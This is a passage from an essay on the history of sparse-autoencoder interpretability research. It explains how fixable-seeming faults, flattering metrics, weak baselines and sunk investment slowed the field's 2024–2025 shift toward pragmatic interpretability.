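It was reasonable to treat the faults as fixable, since OpenAI had greatly reduced the number of dead latents and gated SAEs had removed shrinkage. It's also hard to know in advance which faults can be fixed. In the 2024 workshop version of the absorption paper, Chanin and colleagues warned that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough, and called absorption a "more fundamental problem". In one comparison, Matryoshka SAEs removed most of the absorption. The warning was correct, because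 Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss itself, but giving up because absorption seemed unfixable would have been premature.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues still found it extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones. But by then they were asking whether SAEs would be useful enough to justify repairing them. A researcher could spend a year fixing one fault after another without answering that question.

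### Scores that could always improve

Some of the usual scores looked impressive, such as the 98.2% of loss recovered for GPT-4. These scores probably didn't mislead the leading teams for long, since OpenAI preferred a comparison that made the results look much worse. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a claim like "90% of the performance was preserved" means very little, because nobody knows what number a particular use requires. Catching deception might require 99%, or it might depend on something the average hardly reflects.

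The scores may have caused more delay by giving researchers something to improve. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled that in the first half of 2024 the team had a mediocre metric and kept trying to improve it. Nanda did not think they had learned much in that time.

The team gave the same account in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. It had started working on SAEs hoping they could describe any activation in readable terms. Six months after the first Anthropic paper, it knew little more about whether they could. New designs had reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody could tell from a smaller error what SAEs were good for. The team called relying on these scores a significant tactical error and thought practical tests would have led to much faster progress. This is the clearest explanation from people who were involved, though they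 gave it with hindsight.

### A positive result that stronger baselines reversed

Few researchers in 2024 compared SAEs with the best simple methods. Casper complained about this at the time. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who led the 113-dataset probing study, made the same point in 2025, having learned from their own work that weak comparisons can mislead.

Kantamneni and Engels began their project as a two-week research sprint and published the results in late 2024, in a forum post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They tested SAE probes on more than 60 datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, and compared them with five ordinary kinds of classifier. The SAE probes won 27% of the comparisons, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. The probes seemed to do even better when some training labels were wrong. With 30% of the labels flipped,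 they beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more errors the share rose above 60%. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

In the experiments with little data, the researchers had taken some care not to favor SAE probes. They picked whichever ordinary classifier scored best on the test set, which gave the baselines an unfair advantage. Even so, the advantages of SAE probes disappeared or shrank when the researchers expanded the post into a paper.

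The apparent gain with noisy labels came partly from choosing the better method after seeing the test scores. When the researchers chose with validation data instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better.

Suppose two methods are equally good, but chance shifts each one's measured AUC by about 0.02. If these shifts are independent, the higher of the two scores will be about 0.011 above the true value on average. Adding any equally good method and taking the higher score would therefore seem to help, whether or not the added method used an SAE.

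Kantamneni and Engels had also believed that only SAE probes could expose the dataset faults they found. Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested running ordinary probes over general text as a check, and the researchers were surprised that these exposed the faults too. Attention pooling then removed much of the gain from using the whole prompt.

The researchers found the pattern discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". They retitled the original post and added a note at the top withdrawing its main conclusion. They still thought SAEs had made the dataset faults considerably easier to find in practice, since Neuronpedia already had the tools for inspecting latents.

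A quick comparison could favour sparse autoencoders, and researchers then needed months to build baselines strong enough to show that the advantage was not real. This helps to explain why a few encouraging results had so much influence in 2024.

### No single decisive failure

Negative results were also hard to interpret because researchers had no list of a model's true features to check SAEs against. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result was strong evidence against SAEs, because it was not yet clear which tasks suited them best. A failure might also mean that the model lacked the concept being tested, as the team suspected with harmful intent.

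Several weak results can still add up to strong evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks SAEs are equally likely to be a breakthrough or a modest tool, and that each failed comparison is twice as likely if they are a modest tool than if they are a breakthrough. One failure raises the probability that they are a modest tool from 50% to 67%, and four raise it to 94%.

The timing fits this explanation well. The unlearning study, AxBench and the 113-dataset study all appeared in the six months before Google DeepMind announced its decision and its own probing results.

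However, the calculation assumes the failures were independent, which is not entirely true. AxBench and both probing studies relied heavily on Gemma Scope, so a weakness specific to those SAEs could have affected all three. The 113-dataset team repeated its core tests on Llama, which reduces this concern.

### Caveats that few people read

Many of the warnings first appeared in limitations sections or on forums and were formally published much later. The absorption work appeared on a forum in September 2024 and at a NeurIPS workshop that winter, but Chanin and colleagues did not give a talk on it at the main conference until 2025. By then they had also strengthened their claim. They had linked absorption to training for sparsity when features occur together in the workshop abstract, but stated in the 2025 abstract that this training causes absorption whenever features form a hierarchy.

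The publication process probably did little to delay specialists, who read the forums. Matryoshka SAEs were available about a year before the NeurIPS talk on the problem they were meant to reduce. No participant has blamed the publication process for the slow change in priorities, so its role is only an inference.

Nanda thought that caveats got lost as findings reached a wider audience. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda estimated that 95% of people read only the first post of a Twitter thread, which has little room for qualifications. People also tend to hear about the most striking successes. The best known was Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in which Anthropic turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Few people asked how hard it would have been to get the same effect with a simpler method.

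This publicity may have affected specialists indirectly by attracting newcomers to SAE research. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributed much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. Nanda said SAEs were "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024.

### The effort already invested

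By 2025, several groups had spent a great deal of time and computing power on SAEs, which may have made them reluctant to stop. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they and much of the field had invested a lot of energy in SAEs. They did not write that this had made them reluctant, so this explanation, too, is partly inferred.

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* admits that interpretability researchers, including its own team, are drawn to "exciting" and "fancy" techniques, and that this often leads to poor decisions. The team thanked their colleague Rohin Shah for having been right about many of these points well before they were. One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of problems in machine learning safety, blamed the field's "genius worship culture" and thought the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". But Casper, one of the most persistent critics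 of sparse autoencoders, was optimistic later in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

Some researchers changed course despite their investment in SAEs. Lee Sharkey had helped to propose SAEs for language models, but according to Garriga-Alonso, Sharkey's group abandoned them for theoretical reasons and began decomposing models' weights instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed faults in SAEs two months before Google DeepMind's announcement. Its co-authors included people who worked on SAEs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

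Some of the investment also made better criticism possible. "A is for Absorption" used more than 200 of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which a small team would have struggled to train. Before good open SAEs were available for a reasonably capable model, supporters could have blamed any failure on a poor SAE or a small model.

### Whether the change was slow

Many of the people who reported faults were also building SAEs. Bloom released the SAEs for GPT-2 and later supervised the absorption study. Gao helped develop TopK SAEs for language models and warned about explanation scores in the same paper. Nanda co-authored the May 2024 comparison of SAEs with supervised dictionaries. These researchers had found most of the specific faults themselves, so it would be wrong to say they were ignoring outside critics.

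Ten months is also a short time in research. A group that stopped work on SAEs when Casper's post appeared would have stopped before anyone had run the comparisons Casper asked for.

Those comparisons could have started sooner, though. Linear probes were an old technique, and open SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small had been available since February 2024. Kantamneni and Engels needed only two weeks for their first version. But that version gave the wrong answer, and a negative result on a model as small as GPT-2 might not have persuaded many people.

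Some researchers think it was a mistake to demand practical results so early. Nanda described several of their arguments to 80,000 Hours. One is that SAEs could match probes after another year of work and far outperform them a year later. Nanda accepted that this might be true but considered it nearly unfalsifiable. Another is that researchers came up with SAEs while aiming for a full understanding of models, so the same ambition may lead to the next useful tool. Nanda disagreed but found this fairly reasonable.

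A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* made the argument more broadly, pointing out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team had already addressed this kind of objection in the post. It agreed that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and wanted some of the field to keep doing it, but expected too many researchers to choose such work anyway because they enjoy it.

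Garriga-Alonso thinks the field has moved too far in the other direction. SAEs had not helped in Garriga-Alonso's own research with small recurrent networks, but they still seemed the best available way to find the concepts a language model uses. Nanda may have contributed to this reaction. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the March 2025 announcement had been written "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention, and that people had often misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work.
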